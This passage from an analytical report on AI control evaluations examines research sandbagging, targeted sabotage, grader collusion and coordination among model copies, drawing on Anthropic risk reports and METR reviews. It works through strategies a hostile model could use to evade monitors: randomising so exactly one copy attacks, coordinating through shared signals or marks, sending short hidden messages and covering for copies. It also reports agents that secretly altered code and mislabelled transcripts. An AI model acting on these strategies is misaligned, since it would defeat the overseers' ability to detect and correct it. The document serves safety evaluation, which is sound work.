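A larger test does not correct a wrong baseline, so an evaluator might do better to use part of the budget on several baselines and report the loss against each. If the model matched its predecessor but did worse than experts on tasks it should find easy, the developer would have reason to investigate.

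### Comparing the two tests

| | Concentrated threat | Diffuse threat |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One attack, from beginning to end | A large set of tasks |
| Outcome | Whether the catastrophe happens before anyone stops it | Average quality of the work against an honest baseline |
| Red team's aim | To succeed once | To do as much total harm as possible before anyone intervenes |
| Length of test | Long enough to complete the attack, repeated hundreds or thousands of times | Hundreds or thousands of tasks per group |
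| What a pass means | Attackers no better than the red team succeed at most at a stated rate | The loss is below a stated limit, if the baseline is right |

The unit of analysis for a diffuse threat depends partly on how the developer responds. If reviewers tighten their checks after the fifth bad result, the result of task 50 affects task 500, and the tasks are no longer independent observations. The evaluator would then have to simulate the whole deployment several times and compare the totals. Twenty simulations of a 1,600-task deployment would require 32,000 tasks, so evaluators may have to settle for shorter simulations.

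### Scoring a diffuse threat by whether anything was caught

An evaluator used to concentrated threats might count a run as a success for the safeguards if reviewers caught at least one harmful action. For a diffuse threat, this score can improve as the harm gets worse. Suppose one agent takes 20 harmful actions, another takes 200, and reviewers catch 2% of harmful actions. The reviewers have a 33% chance of catching the first agent at least once and a 98% chance of catching the second. The safeguards would appear three times as effective against the second agent, although about 196 of its harmful actions would get through, compared with about 20 of the first agent's.

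The score is reasonable only if the attack ends the first time the agent is caught and the developer can repair the damage done before then. Otherwise, the evaluator should measure the harm that remains at the end.

The reverse rule, which counts a run as a failure if even one harmful action gets through, is no better. Nearly every set of safeguards would fail over hundreds of tasks, so the developer could not tell safeguards that let through five harmful actions from ones that let through 500.

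### Scoring a concentrated threat by its average

Averages can hide important differences between safeguards when a single successful attack is a catastrophe. Safeguards that stop 99% of attacks and safeguards that stop 99.9% differ by less than one percentage point, but the first would allow ten times as many catastrophes. If the evaluator averages quality over all of an agent's tasks, the difference may disappear. One stolen copy of a model's weights among 10,000 well-written programs would barely change the average.

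An average over different attacks can mislead even more than an average catch rate, and for the same reason. If one of 100 plans always works and the rest always fail, the average success rate is 1%, but a hostile model could choose the plan that works. Similarly, if a plan works on only one task in 100, the model could wait for that task. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate of the best plan on the tasks where the agent would choose to use it.

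Picking the plan that did best in testing can also overstate how well it works. If each of 100 plans works 1% of the time and the red team tries each one 20 times, there is an 82% chance that at least one plan will succeed twice or more and appear to work at least 10% of the time. To avoid this error, the evaluator can use the first runs to choose a plan and then measure its success rate in new runs.

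## Sabotage of research as the main diffuse threat

An honest baseline is especially hard to establish for research, because nobody knows in advance what a good researcher would have found. When the research is meant to make later models safe, a hostile model would also have a reason to do it badly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has assessed this danger in a series of risk reports since 2025. It distinguishes diffuse sandbagging, in which the model repeatedly does poor work and each failure looks like a lack of ability, from targeted sabotage, in which the model spoils a few results that a lot depends on.

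### Why safety research is the standard case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ways a model might sandbag. The model could write buggy or slow code, report fake data, spend too long on experiments, pursue unpromising ideas, or give false answers where people rely on its judgement, even on small questions such as the cause of a bug. Honest models make most of these mistakes too. A model would be sandbagging only if it made them deliberately, and the visible sign would be that it made them more often than people would expect from its general ability.

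Research results are hard to grade. Tests can show whether a program for storing appointments works, but there are no known answers against which to check a method for detecting hidden goals in a model. If an agent reports that the method did not work, a reviewer can check the code and the arithmetic, but someone would have to redo the research to find out whether a better attempt would have succeeded.

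Honest agents' experiments also fail often. Suppose 60 of one agent's 100 experiments fail, compared with 50 of another agent's 100 on similar work. Two honest agents that each fail half the time would differ by at least ten failures about 18% of the time, so this gap is weak evidence of sabotage. Real projects are rarely similar enough for even this comparison.

The damage may appear only in a later model. If sandbagging delays a new safety test by six months, the developer may train and release its next model without the test. It may have retired the sandbagging model by the time the successor causes harm. For this reason, Anthropic treats sabotage as an intermediate outcome that creates the conditions for a later catastrophe. It prioritizes forms of sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half.

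### How the two threats differ

Anthropic describes each threat by its frequency (how often the model would have to misbehave) and its complexity (how difficult the hardest single action would be). Diffuse sandbagging has high frequency and low complexity because the model has to take a great many opportunities to appear inept, but each one is easy. The model also can't perform much worse than it does in other fields, because a large gap would prompt an investigation.

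Targeted sabotage is infrequent and complex. A model might insert a very damaging bug or tamper with a few experiments to reverse their results. Anthropic focuses on actions that would look clearly misaligned to anyone who saw them but are rare enough for people to overlook. The model would have to find an important result that people trust and change it without leaving obvious traces. It might also try to persuade researchers that an odd result needs no explanation.

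Suppose a company runs 200 experiments to decide whether a monitoring method is reliable enough to use. A sandbagging agent might do mediocre work on 80 of them, causing the team to abandon a good method or take an extra year to develop it. A saboteur might instead alter the one experiment that convinces the team a bad method works. That experiment is a critical output, as defined earlier, and altering it resembles a concentrated threat in the number of actions involved and the strength of the evidence of sabotage.

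Ordinary scientific caution protects better against targeted sabotage than against sandbagging. Anthropic tries not to rely heavily on any one experiment, and it investigates findings more thoroughly the more depends on them. If an agent has a 50% chance of falsifying any one experiment undetected, and a conclusion requires three independent experiments to agree, the agent would succeed 12.5% of the time. Repeating experiments protects less against sandbagging if the same model does the work, since it can do poor work each time.

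Anthropic also expects that catching even a small share of targeted attempts would usually be enough, because it would then search for the others. But the chance of catching any depends on how many there are. If reviewers catch 10% of attempts, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20, but only a 27% chance of catching at least one of three. The argument is therefore strong against a clumsy model that tries often and weaker against one that waits for a few good opportunities, which is the behaviour that defines the threat. Anthropic responds that Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report, was not skilled enough to be so selective.

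### The argument from the pilot report to February 2026

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 and concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the report, which covered nine pathways to catastrophe, starting with diffuse sandbagging and targeted sabotage of safety research. A central claim in Anthropic's full pilot report (2025) was that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals. The evidence for this included an audit of its behaviour, trials with deliberately misaligned models, and experience after release.

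The February 2026 report reached nearly the same overall conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic based this conclusion on four claims: its past models and training methods gave little reason to expect dangerous goals; an assessment of Opus 4.6 had found none; the model probably could not have deceived that assessment; and it was not good enough at hidden reasoning and long tasks to carry out ambitious plans under the existing safeguards.

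The absence of dangerous goals was the most important mitigating factor for diffuse sandbagging. Anthropic rated it as strong there but only moderate for targeted sabotage, because a model has to sandbag in many unrelated situations to do serious damage. It would need a consistent motive to do that, and an assessment would have many chances to see signs of one. Targeted sabotage might be triggered by a single unusual situation that the assessment might never have included.

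Anthropic rated the other protections against diffuse sandbagging as weak. It thought a model that sandbagged regularly would probably mention its intentions in its written reasoning often enough for someone to notice. But when the motive and method are obvious from the task, the model may not need to reason about them in writing, so its reasoning would not reveal the sandbagging. Training on programming and machine-learning tasks discourages poor work on tasks that can be checked, and Anthropic expected some of this effect to carry over to safety research. It saw models improve at similar rates on safety tasks and on tests of general ability, although it did not directly train them to do well at safety research.

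The remaining protection was that people still took part in every critical area of research. Anthropic therefore judged that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard. Even if that is correct, the loss could be large. With a fourfold slowdown, a team that could have finished 24 consecutive two-week experiments in a year would finish six.

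According to a note in the report, Anthropic's argument that its safeguards would stop a few acute acts of sabotage does not directly cover diffuse, simple misbehaviour. For that, Anthropic relies mainly on evidence about the model's goals and on the model's inability to deceive the assessment. In safety-case terms, the argument about diffuse sandbagging is mostly one from trustworthiness. A control evaluation assumes that the model is hostile, so it cannot rely on the only factor that Anthropic rated as strong.

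### What changed with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company used more autonomously than any earlier one. It separated evidence about whether the model would attempt harm from evidence about whether an attempt would succeed. The table compares the update's ratings of the factors that reduce each risk with the ratings from February.

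| Mitigating factor | Diffuse sandbagging, February | Diffuse sandbagging, April | Targeted sabotage, February | Targeted sabotage, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model probably has no inclination to do it | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring and related safeguards | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| People do not fully rely on the model | Weak | Moderate | Not listed | Weak |
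| Training discourages sandbagging on similar tasks | Weak | Weak | Not listed | Not listed |

Anthropic was less confident than it had been with earlier models that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the harms under consideration. This was because the model was more capable, including at some of the skills it would need to hide its behaviour, and because when trying to finish difficult tasks, it sometimes took actions it should not have. The jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was also larger than between earlier releases, so the good record of past models was weaker evidence about this one. Anthropic still called the overall risk very low, but higher than for previous models.

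The rating for human checks on research rose from weak to moderate, although people had started to give the model more work. In February, Anthropic had pointed to its limited dependence on AI. In April, it argued that researchers did not trust Mythos Preview to be reliable, so they reviewed its work, validated important results and looked for bugs. These precautions are meant for honest mistakes but can also catch deliberate ones. For any project that was the main priority of at least one employee, Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely to produce fundamentally wrong conclusions about the project as a whole. It repeated the estimate that sandbagging would probably make an experiment take no more than four times as long.

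This protection weakens as models improve, as Anthropic expected, because people check a model's work less often when it is more reliable. The condition about priorities also doesn't cover small safety projects that nobody treats as their main job. These projects would get less attention, so a sandbagging model could do more damage there.

Anthropic also narrowed its definition of the risk between the two reports. The February definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the April definition excluded honest mistakes. The narrower definition suits an assessment of misaligned behaviour, but it is hard to apply to sandbagging, where the problem is telling deliberate failures from honest ones. A developer loses the same research time either way, so it has reason to measure the total loss before deciding on the cause.

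The April update claims most explicitly that people would notice serious sandbagging. Anthropic accepted that rare and mild sandbagging might go undetected, but thought it would do little harm. It expected researchers to notice frequent and severe sandbagging during internal trial use, because they pay close attention to the quality of the model's research.

### The August 2026 report

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's next full report raised the overall risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents are not evidence that a model was sandbagging on research, so the higher rating does not by itself mean that Anthropic had become more worried about this threat.

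Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It classifies misalignment by whether the company already knows about it and by whether it is pervasive, affecting a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in some. Anthropic considered unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because it judged that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being noticed.

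The report treats diffuse sandbagging separately from other reversible threats. For those other threats, Anthropic argues that a model would probably make several attempts, that some would occur where the company was monitoring, that the company would detect at least one, and that it would then respond. If each step held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold 66% of the time. The last two steps are the difficult ones for sandbagging. Researchers may see a hundred bad pieces of work without recognising any as sandbagging, and a developer would have little reason to withdraw a model over mistakes that look ordinary.

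Anthropic nevertheless concludes that catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging is "likely to be mitigated" if it results from known or context-dependent misalignment. It reasons that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that people might catch it, though it accepts that sandbagging is hard to detect. This argument is less than a page long, compared with about six pages for the other reversible threats.

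That conclusion does not cover a model with a hidden and pervasive motive to sandbag, which is the closest match to the opponent in a control evaluation. Anthropic says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" for catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment in general. The low estimate of overall risk therefore depends more on such a model being improbable than on Anthropic's ability to contain it. The report lists several ways this estimate could be wrong, including stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes its models have, sudden changes as models grow, and models that recognise tests more often than expected.

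### METR's disagreement

Anthropic also published its February argument about sabotage as a separate report on Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version in March. METR found the evidence generally clear but questioned the strength of the reasoning in several places. It disagreed mainly about how likely the alignment assessment was to reveal a misaligned model. METR thought the results might be weaker evidence than they appeared because the model could recognise when it was being tested.

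This objection matters more for diffuse sandbagging than for most other threats, because the argument about sandbagging depends heavily on the assessment. Suppose that before the assessment there is a 5% chance that a model would sandbag on safety research, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. The table shows how much a clean result would reduce that chance.

| Chance that the assessment reveals a sandbagging model | Chance that the model would sandbag, after a clean result |
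|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 4.0% |

If an assessment had a sensitivity of 20%, a clean result would hardly change the developer's estimate. The relevant figure is the sensitivity to sandbagging, because an assessment might catch nearly every model that lies openly or tries to steal its own weights and still miss most of those that deliberately do mediocre research.

Anthropic has given reasons to think the sensitivity is higher than METR fears. In April, it added data from trial use inside the company to the assessment. This work is real, so recognisable tests are less of a problem. Anthropic also argued that a model would have to hide its motive extremely reliably to show no sign of it across so many tasks. Both points are weaker for simple underperformance than for a plan the model has to reason about in writing. Anthropic said underperformance probably does not require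 written reasoning and may look like innocent error.

METR returned to the subject in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of the August report as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. A heading in thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. The two organisations thus disagreed more about how well the argument supported the conclusion than about the conclusion itself. Because the review relied only on Anthropic's own report, METR could find gaps in the reasoning but could not independently establish how often the models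 sandbagged.

### Experiments with planted saboteurs

Researchers can test an audit's sensitivity by creating a model organism, which is a model with a known fault, and checking whether auditors find the fault. Anthropic refers to such exercises in both the February report and the April update.

In one experiment, automated audits found seven of ten planted behaviours, and one of the three they missed was a form of passive research sandbagging. With only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%, and an average over different behaviours is a poor guide to how well audits detect any one of them. The miss is more informative here than the average because developers depend on audits most for detecting this behaviour.

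In another study, auditors identified all three models that researchers had turned into overt saboteurs. This is encouraging, but a method that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Because the saboteurs were overt, the result is also better evidence about conspicuous misbehaviour than about a model that underperforms. Together, the two experiments suggest that audits are better at detecting active misbehaviour than underperformance.

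Planted faults may differ from natural ones. Anthropic found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce models that were coherently or subtly misaligned, which is some evidence that such models are unlikely to arise by accident. But it ran those experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, and warned that the findings might not apply to the much more capable Mythos Preview.

Models have also interfered with work without being trained to sabotage it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. The mislabelling resembles research sabotage because developers use AI models to sort and grade the records of other models. A few wrong labels could hide a particular failure, and a small bias across thousands of labels could distort the overall results. These case studies of artificial,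 high-stakes situations show that current models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary research.

An experiment on sandbagging would ideally test separately whether the model underperforms when it has a motive, whether anyone notices the poor work, and, if so, whether they suspect the model's motives or blame its ability. An audit that gives auditors a suspect model and asks them to find the fault answers none of these questions completely, since researchers in a company would not know there was anything to look for.

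### Would anyone notice in time?

Anthropic's claim that researchers would notice severe sandbagging is plausible for work they understand well. If an agent needed a month for an experiment that a colleague could do in a week, the team would probably complain, try another model or do the work themselves. This weakens the objection that low effort and low ability look alike, because the team can limit the damage without knowing why the work is poor.

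But how people respond depends on what they expect. If they judge a new model against the previous one, the new model can hold back much of its improvement and still satisfy them. Close attention helps researchers recognise bad work, but they still won't know what the model could have achieved.

The objection is strongest when models contribute ideas. Researchers can notice slow code or a result that does not replicate more easily than they can tell that a model has withheld its best proposal. Anthropic itself expects monitoring to be less effective when models suggest hypotheses and interpret results than when they write code. As models do more of that work, research may suffer most in the areas where people have the least to compare it with.

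One possible test is to compare progress in safety research with progress in other research, since a model that sandbags only on safety work should improve less at it. Anthropic observed that safety and capability scores improve in similar ways. This is only modest evidence against selective sandbagging, because the scores come from tasks with checkable answers, where sandbagging is easier to detect and less likely to survive training. In February, Anthropic said it was not confident it could detect sandbagging from unusually poor performance in particular areas of research, because the areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure.

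Such a comparison would also need a lot of data. The evaluator would compare an old and a new model on safety tasks and on other tasks, which makes four groups. Because all four averages contain random error, each group would need about twice as many tasks as in a two-group comparison. Detecting a shortfall of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 3,200 tasks per group, or 12,800 in all, while 128 per group would be enough to detect a shortfall of half a standard deviation. A large company could collect that many, so for severe sandbagging the main obstacle is finding comparable tasks.

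A model could evade the comparison by holding back on every task. That would be harder to sustain, because developers train their models to do well on checkable tasks and might replace a model that performed poorly at everything. The comparison is therefore most useful against a model that holds back only on some tasks, which is the form of sandbagging a hostile model would have the best chance of sustaining.

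Even if people notice the sabotage, they may notice too late. Anthropic argues that most of the harm from targeted sabotage would be reversible if someone caught it reasonably quickly. For example, a team can rerun a falsified experiment and correct the conclusion. After diffuse sandbagging, the team can redo the work but cannot recover the time. If a safety project runs at half speed for a year before anyone finds out, it has lost six months, and whether that matters depends on what the developer built or released in the meantime. The developer could delay its next model until the safety work was finished, but if it kept to its schedule, it would release the model with less protection.

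The time available may also shrink as AI does more of the research. thezvi reproduces several criticisms of Anthropic, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. The figure does not show how much of that work people reviewed, but it suggests that the argument from limited dependence on AI has weakened since February. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its monitoring did not cover every deployment and might miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. Companies use such filings to list what could go wrong, so the warning does not indicate how likely these failures are.

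A control evaluation could measure whether researchers would notice sabotage. The evaluator would assign agents to real but low-risk projects and instruct some of them to underperform, without telling the researchers which ones. At the end of each project, the researchers would record whether they were satisfied with the work and whether they suspected sabotage. The evaluator would separately measure how much worse the sabotaged work was than an honest baseline.

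If researchers reported suspicions on 30% of sandbagged projects and 20% of honest ones, a project that raised suspicion would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and one that didn't would have a ratio of 0.875. Ten projects, three of them suspicious, would give a combined ratio of only about 1.3, so Anthropic would have learned almost nothing about its model. If the rates were 80% and 5%, three suspicious projects in a row would give a ratio of about 4,100, and Anthropic's expectation that its staff would notice sandbagging would have much better support.

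## Memory and coordination between tasks and between copies

A model could deliberately do poor research in a hundred separate tasks without remembering any of them. Other attacks require information from earlier tasks. If the third step of an attack works only after the second, the agent taking the third step has to find out whether the second is done. That agent may be a new copy of the model, with no record of earlier tasks.

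### Five kinds of memory

An agent's working context is the running record it reads before each action, so the agent can look up exactly what it did earlier in the task. But the context has a maximum length, and a new task starts with an empty one.

When the record of a long task approaches this limit, software can replace the older part with a summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature for this called compaction. A summary keeps only what its writer thought important. Suppose the calendar agent's summary included the fact that error reports now contain more detail, but left out that the detail was people's appointments. The agent could then make the reports public by mistake.

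A memory file is text that an agent saves for later tasks, such as the calendar agent's note about how the program stores times. The agent chooses what to write in it, and people can read it.

Earlier steps also leave traces in the environment that nobody wrote as messages, such as changed code, logs and closed tickets. A later copy can often use these traces to learn what an earlier copy did, though not always why.

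Copies can also send each other messages. An agent can give parts of its task to subagents, which are copies it starts itself, and read their reports. Copies working on unrelated tasks can communicate through any channel they can both access, such as a company's internal chat.

All five were ordinary features of Anthropic's agents by early 2026. The *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February, discusses sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 that use memory, context compression or subagents, and notes that the copies in such a session can look like a single model to the user. It also lists shared code edits and internal messages among the channels an agent could use. By April, Anthropic staff often gave Mythos Preview tasks that lasted hours or a day. An evaluator who treats such a session as one trajectory should record where summaries and subagents appear in it, because its actions may come from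 different copies that had read different text.

Memory can also determine whether a model misbehaves. Anthropic trained a model to put bugs and flaws into code, but only once the model had worked in several contexts with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the problem, even though Anthropic had not trained the model to disguise the behaviour or to avoid mentioning it in other situations. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, and a separate tool flagged the data used to train the model.

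Anthropic argues that a real model with this fault would do no harm unless the company began using its models in a way that triggered the fault, for example by introducing a new tool. Developers therefore have good reason to repeat an audit whenever they add a memory feature, because an audit that starts every conversation afresh would never trigger a fault that depends on memory.

### Imperfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

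In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew, such as its own earlier moves. The idea suits AI agents well because, as *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out, it is clear what they will remember, whereas human forgetting is hard to predict. The paper's examples include a driving assistant that takes over whenever the driver makes a major error. If the assistant kept no record, it could not tell its first intervention from its fifth. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) adds that designers can build agents to discard information deliberately, and names testing agents before deployment as another possible application.

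The same mathematics applies to teams. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) explains that a team can be represented as one player with imperfect recall, who forgets what the other members saw and did whenever a new member moves. Copies of a model fit this description if they share a goal, and their shared weights also give them the same strategy.

Memory affects how such a player can use chance. It can draw a complete plan at random before the game begins (a mixed strategy) or make a separate random choice at each move (a behaviour strategy). In *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953), Harold Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by choosing move by move, because for every mixed strategy, some behaviour strategy produces each possible result with the same probability, whatever the other players do.

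Suppose an agent has 100 tasks and wants to take a harmful action in exactly one of them, with every task equally likely so that defenders cannot predict which. It could draw a number from 1 to 100 at the start and act in that task. If it remembers everything, it can get the same result by deciding task by task. It acts in the first task with probability 1/100. If it has not yet acted, it acts in the second with probability 1/99, in the third with probability 1/98, and so on, until the last task, where it acts for certain.

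This rule works only if the agent knows whether it has already acted. An agent that starts each task with an empty context does not know this, and it would also forget a number drawn at the start. Kuhn's theorem fails without recall because the agent cannot base its later choices on its earlier ones.

### One action among 100 copies

The same problem arises for 100 copies of a model that receive identical instructions and cannot communicate. Suppose the attack fails if no copy acts and is exposed if more than one does. A deterministic rule would make the copies either all act or all hold back, so they need to randomise. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* points out that a single player with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomise, but one with imperfect recall may have to.

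If each of n copies acts independently with probability p, then

P(exactly one acts) = n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If each of n copies acts independently with probability p, the chance that exactly one acts is highest when p is 1/n. With 100 copies that each act with probability 1/100, exactly one acts 37% of the time, none acts 37% of the time, and two or more act 26% of the time.

Each copy would also have to know how many copies were running. If they assumed 100 but only 20 were running, there would be an 82% chance that none acted. If 500 were running, there would be a 96% chance that two or more acted.

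Anthropic applies the same calculation to a single model that has many opportunities to attack and decides on each one independently. Even if the model attacked at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, it would attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time. (Anthropic's printed formula omits a "one minus", but its percentages are correct.) Anthropic uses this to support its expectation that a model which attacked at all would probably do so several times.

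The calculation supports that expectation less than it seems to. In most of the 63% of cases, the model never attacks. When it attacks at least once, it attacks again only 42% of the time. Repeated attacks become more likely than a single attack only if the model averages more than about 1.26 attacks.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could take a harmless action at a specified low rate. Some earlier models could when they had an obvious source of randomness or when the researchers suggested a method. Mythos Preview acted less often than specified. In more realistic conditions without such help, the rate fell to zero for every model tested. This suggests that current models would be bad at attacking exactly once, but because they erred towards never acting, this weakness does not make several attacks more likely.

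### What a shared signal changes

Showing all 100 copies the same random number, which changes every day, does not help them coordinate if they are otherwise identical. Whatever the number, each copy has the same probability of acting, so the chance that exactly one acts is still at most 37%. To divide up the work, the copies need something that distinguishes them, such as different task numbers.

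If each copy has a different number, a fixed plan such as "copy 17 acts" ensures that exactly one copy acts. But defenders who worked out the plan would know which copy to watch. If the copies also share a signal, they can use it to choose a different copy each day, and defenders who know the plan can't predict the choice unless they also see the signal.

| What the copies have | Best chance that exactly one acts | Could defenders who know the plan predict which one? |
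|---|---|---|
| Nothing that distinguishes them | 37% | No |
| A shared signal only | 37% | No |
| Different numbers and a fixed plan | 100% | Yes |
| Different numbers and a shared signal | 100% | Only if they see the signal |

A shared signal is more useful by itself when copies have to do the same thing at the same time. If three copies must act on the same day and each picks one of ten days at random, they all pick the same day 1% of the time. If a shared signal determines the day, they always act together. Robert Aumann described this kind of arrangement, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. In one version, a mediator privately recommends a move to each player. A mediator could also get exactly one of 100 copies to act, by telling that copy to act and the other 99 to hold back.

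A very small amount of persistent state can have a similar effect. Suppose the copies run one after another, and the first to act leaves a mark that shows the rest only that a copy has acted. Each copy acts with probability 5% unless it finds the mark. There is then a 99.4% chance that exactly one copy acts, and no chance that more than one does. The mark also undermines an assumption behind Anthropic's calculation, that a model decides about each opportunity independently.

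*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* gives an example of a game in which giving one player perfect recall leaves both players worse off. But in a purely competitive game, extra memory cannot hurt a team that plays as well as possible, because the team could always ignore what it remembers. Evaluators who treat attackers and defenders as pure opponents can therefore assume that giving attackers more memory will not weaken the best possible attack.

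*Simplifying imperfect recall games* notes that finding the best strategy in games with imperfect recall is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, and identifies some special classes that are easier. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studies which equilibrium concepts apply when players forget and how hard each is to compute. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) builds on this work with algorithms and benchmarks. The difficulty gives defenders only limited protection, because it applies to finding the best strategy in the hardest cases. An attack needs only a good enough plan, and some problems, like that of the 100 copies, are easy.

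### Anthropic's argument about complex plans

Anthropic argues that a complicated harmful plan could not spread to many copies of its models without somebody noticing. Such a plan might list the steps for different copies to take and the signals for coordinating them. The argument also applies within a single long session, where a plan would have to survive compaction. Anthropic changed some of the argument's several premises between February and April 2026.

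One premise is that a single copy cannot do enough damage by itself. In February, Anthropic said that a copy triggered into harmful behaviour during a Claude Code session was very unlikely to have the access needed to cause a catastrophe before its context ran out. The matching passage from April does not repeat this claim. If a developer gives one copy more access and longer tasks, that copy may be able to complete an attack within one context.

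Anthropic also assumes that a model cannot do much complex planning without writing its reasoning down. It judged that Opus 4.6 was too weak at planning without written reasoning to design very complex sabotage plans covertly, partly because the model did worse at sabotage in tests where researchers disabled or monitored its written reasoning. In April, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had somewhat stronger covert capabilities, though still low in absolute terms. Further improvement would weaken the assumption, which never applied to plans simple enough to need no written reasoning.

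The plan must also be recognisable when a copy writes it down. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests that the original wording contained no hidden information the model needed. Recent models also struggle to invent complex codes that a monitor cannot read. But both findings are only indirect evidence about messages between copies. In February, Anthropic said it expected that Opus 4.6 did not generally put encoded content in its output, but had no direct evidence for this.

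A short message is harder to rule out than a long one. If every copy already knew the same 16 plans, a message would need only four bits of information to pick one of them. Anthropic's argument is about long plans and does not cover this case.

Someone also has to monitor the channels. In February, Anthropic described them as plain text that automated systems or employees monitored. In April, it conceded that copies might write text that people could not interpret or find unmonitored channels, but it considered the remaining risk low. The monitoring covered most, but not all, of the company's use of agents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, because it had overlooked unintended internet access in its own evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

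Copies could also communicate outside the company, where there is less monitoring, for example with other agents on the open internet. Anthropic thought this risk was low for Mythos Preview, partly because few customers could use it, which would not be true of a model on general release. Its other reason was that any harmful plan that spread back into the company would lead to actions there, which would face the usual checks.

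The argument is strongest for plans that have to spread widely. Anthropic expects that if a large piece of unusual information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one employee would probably come across it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody notices the plan in any one copy's work. The chance that somebody notices it is then about 95% if it spreads to 300 copies, but only about 3% if it spreads to three. This calculation assumes that each copy gives people an independent chance to notice. If the text looked harmless to everyone who read it, spreading it to more copies would do little to raise the chance of detection.

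Noticing the plan helps only if there is still time to respond. In February, Anthropic said that most routes to catastrophe would probably take at least a few days to become irreversible. In April, it limited the argument to attacks that take days and damage that the company could repair. Anthropic also expects a model's first attempt to spread a plan to fail and be noticed. But employees may not recognise a failed attempt, because a garbled instruction in a notes file could look like an ordinary mistake.

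Anthropic acknowledges that someone could get around most of these obstacles by tampering with the training data so that the model learns detailed instructions about what to do and how to coordinate. Every copy would then know the plan without receiving a message. Anthropic considers this very unlikely. In February it also questioned how useful such instructions would be, because the copies would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen.

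### Whether models would cover for each other

Collusion could also happen between a model and the model that checks it. Anthropic uses Claude models to grade and monitor other Claude models, so a grader might deliberately overlook bad behaviour by a similar model. Anthropic considers this unlikely for three main reasons.

Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading records that the graders had assessed. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the graders' scores. They found few important misses and no signs of deliberate tampering. The strength of this evidence depends on how many records they read. If they read 100 random records and found no tampering, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of tampering at 3%. That would rule out routine collusion, but not a grader that covered for a model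 only when the stakes were high. In February, Anthropic also noted that it had read only a handful of the records from one of its main tests of hidden side tasks.

Anthropic also tested whether models would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of themselves, and saw nothing concerning. But it ran only a few of these tests, and another Claude model did most of the grading. In April, Anthropic added that the scenarios were probably not very realistic, so the models may have recognised them as tests.

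When evaluating Opus 4.6, Anthropic also measured whether models favoured their own work when they knew it was theirs. Sonnet 4.5 did so modestly in ambiguous cases, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 hardly did so at all. This is evidence against ordinary favouritism, but a hostile model might have other reasons to cover for a copy, which the test did not measure.

A grader can collude without receiving a message. If it shares a harmful goal with the model it is checking, it may recognise what that model is doing and choose not to report it. Anthropic accepts that using one agent to check another depends on their failures being independent. If each model fails in 1% of situations, both fail together once in 10,000 situations when their failures are independent, but once in 100 when the same situations trigger both. Using a different model as the grader could help, but models trained on similar data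 may still share faults.

### Remembering a plan and rederiving it

A copy can continue an attack by remembering the plan or by working it out again. In the calendar program, one copy might leave a note that the error reports now contain appointments and that the next step is to make them public. A later copy that follows the note is remembering the plan. A copy without a note might rederive the plan by reading the code, seeing that the reports contain appointments, and realising that publishing them would serve its goal.

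Rederiving depends on stable goals, because if a model has the same harmful goal in every context, each copy can look for ways to advance it without instructions from the others. Anthropic makes this point when discussing coherent misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues a harmful goal. Such a model might take small actions in one context that make a larger one possible later. A model that becomes hostile only in rare situations would need to influence what later copies read, or to encounter the same triggers repeatedly.

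How much copies have to remember depends on how the harm combines.

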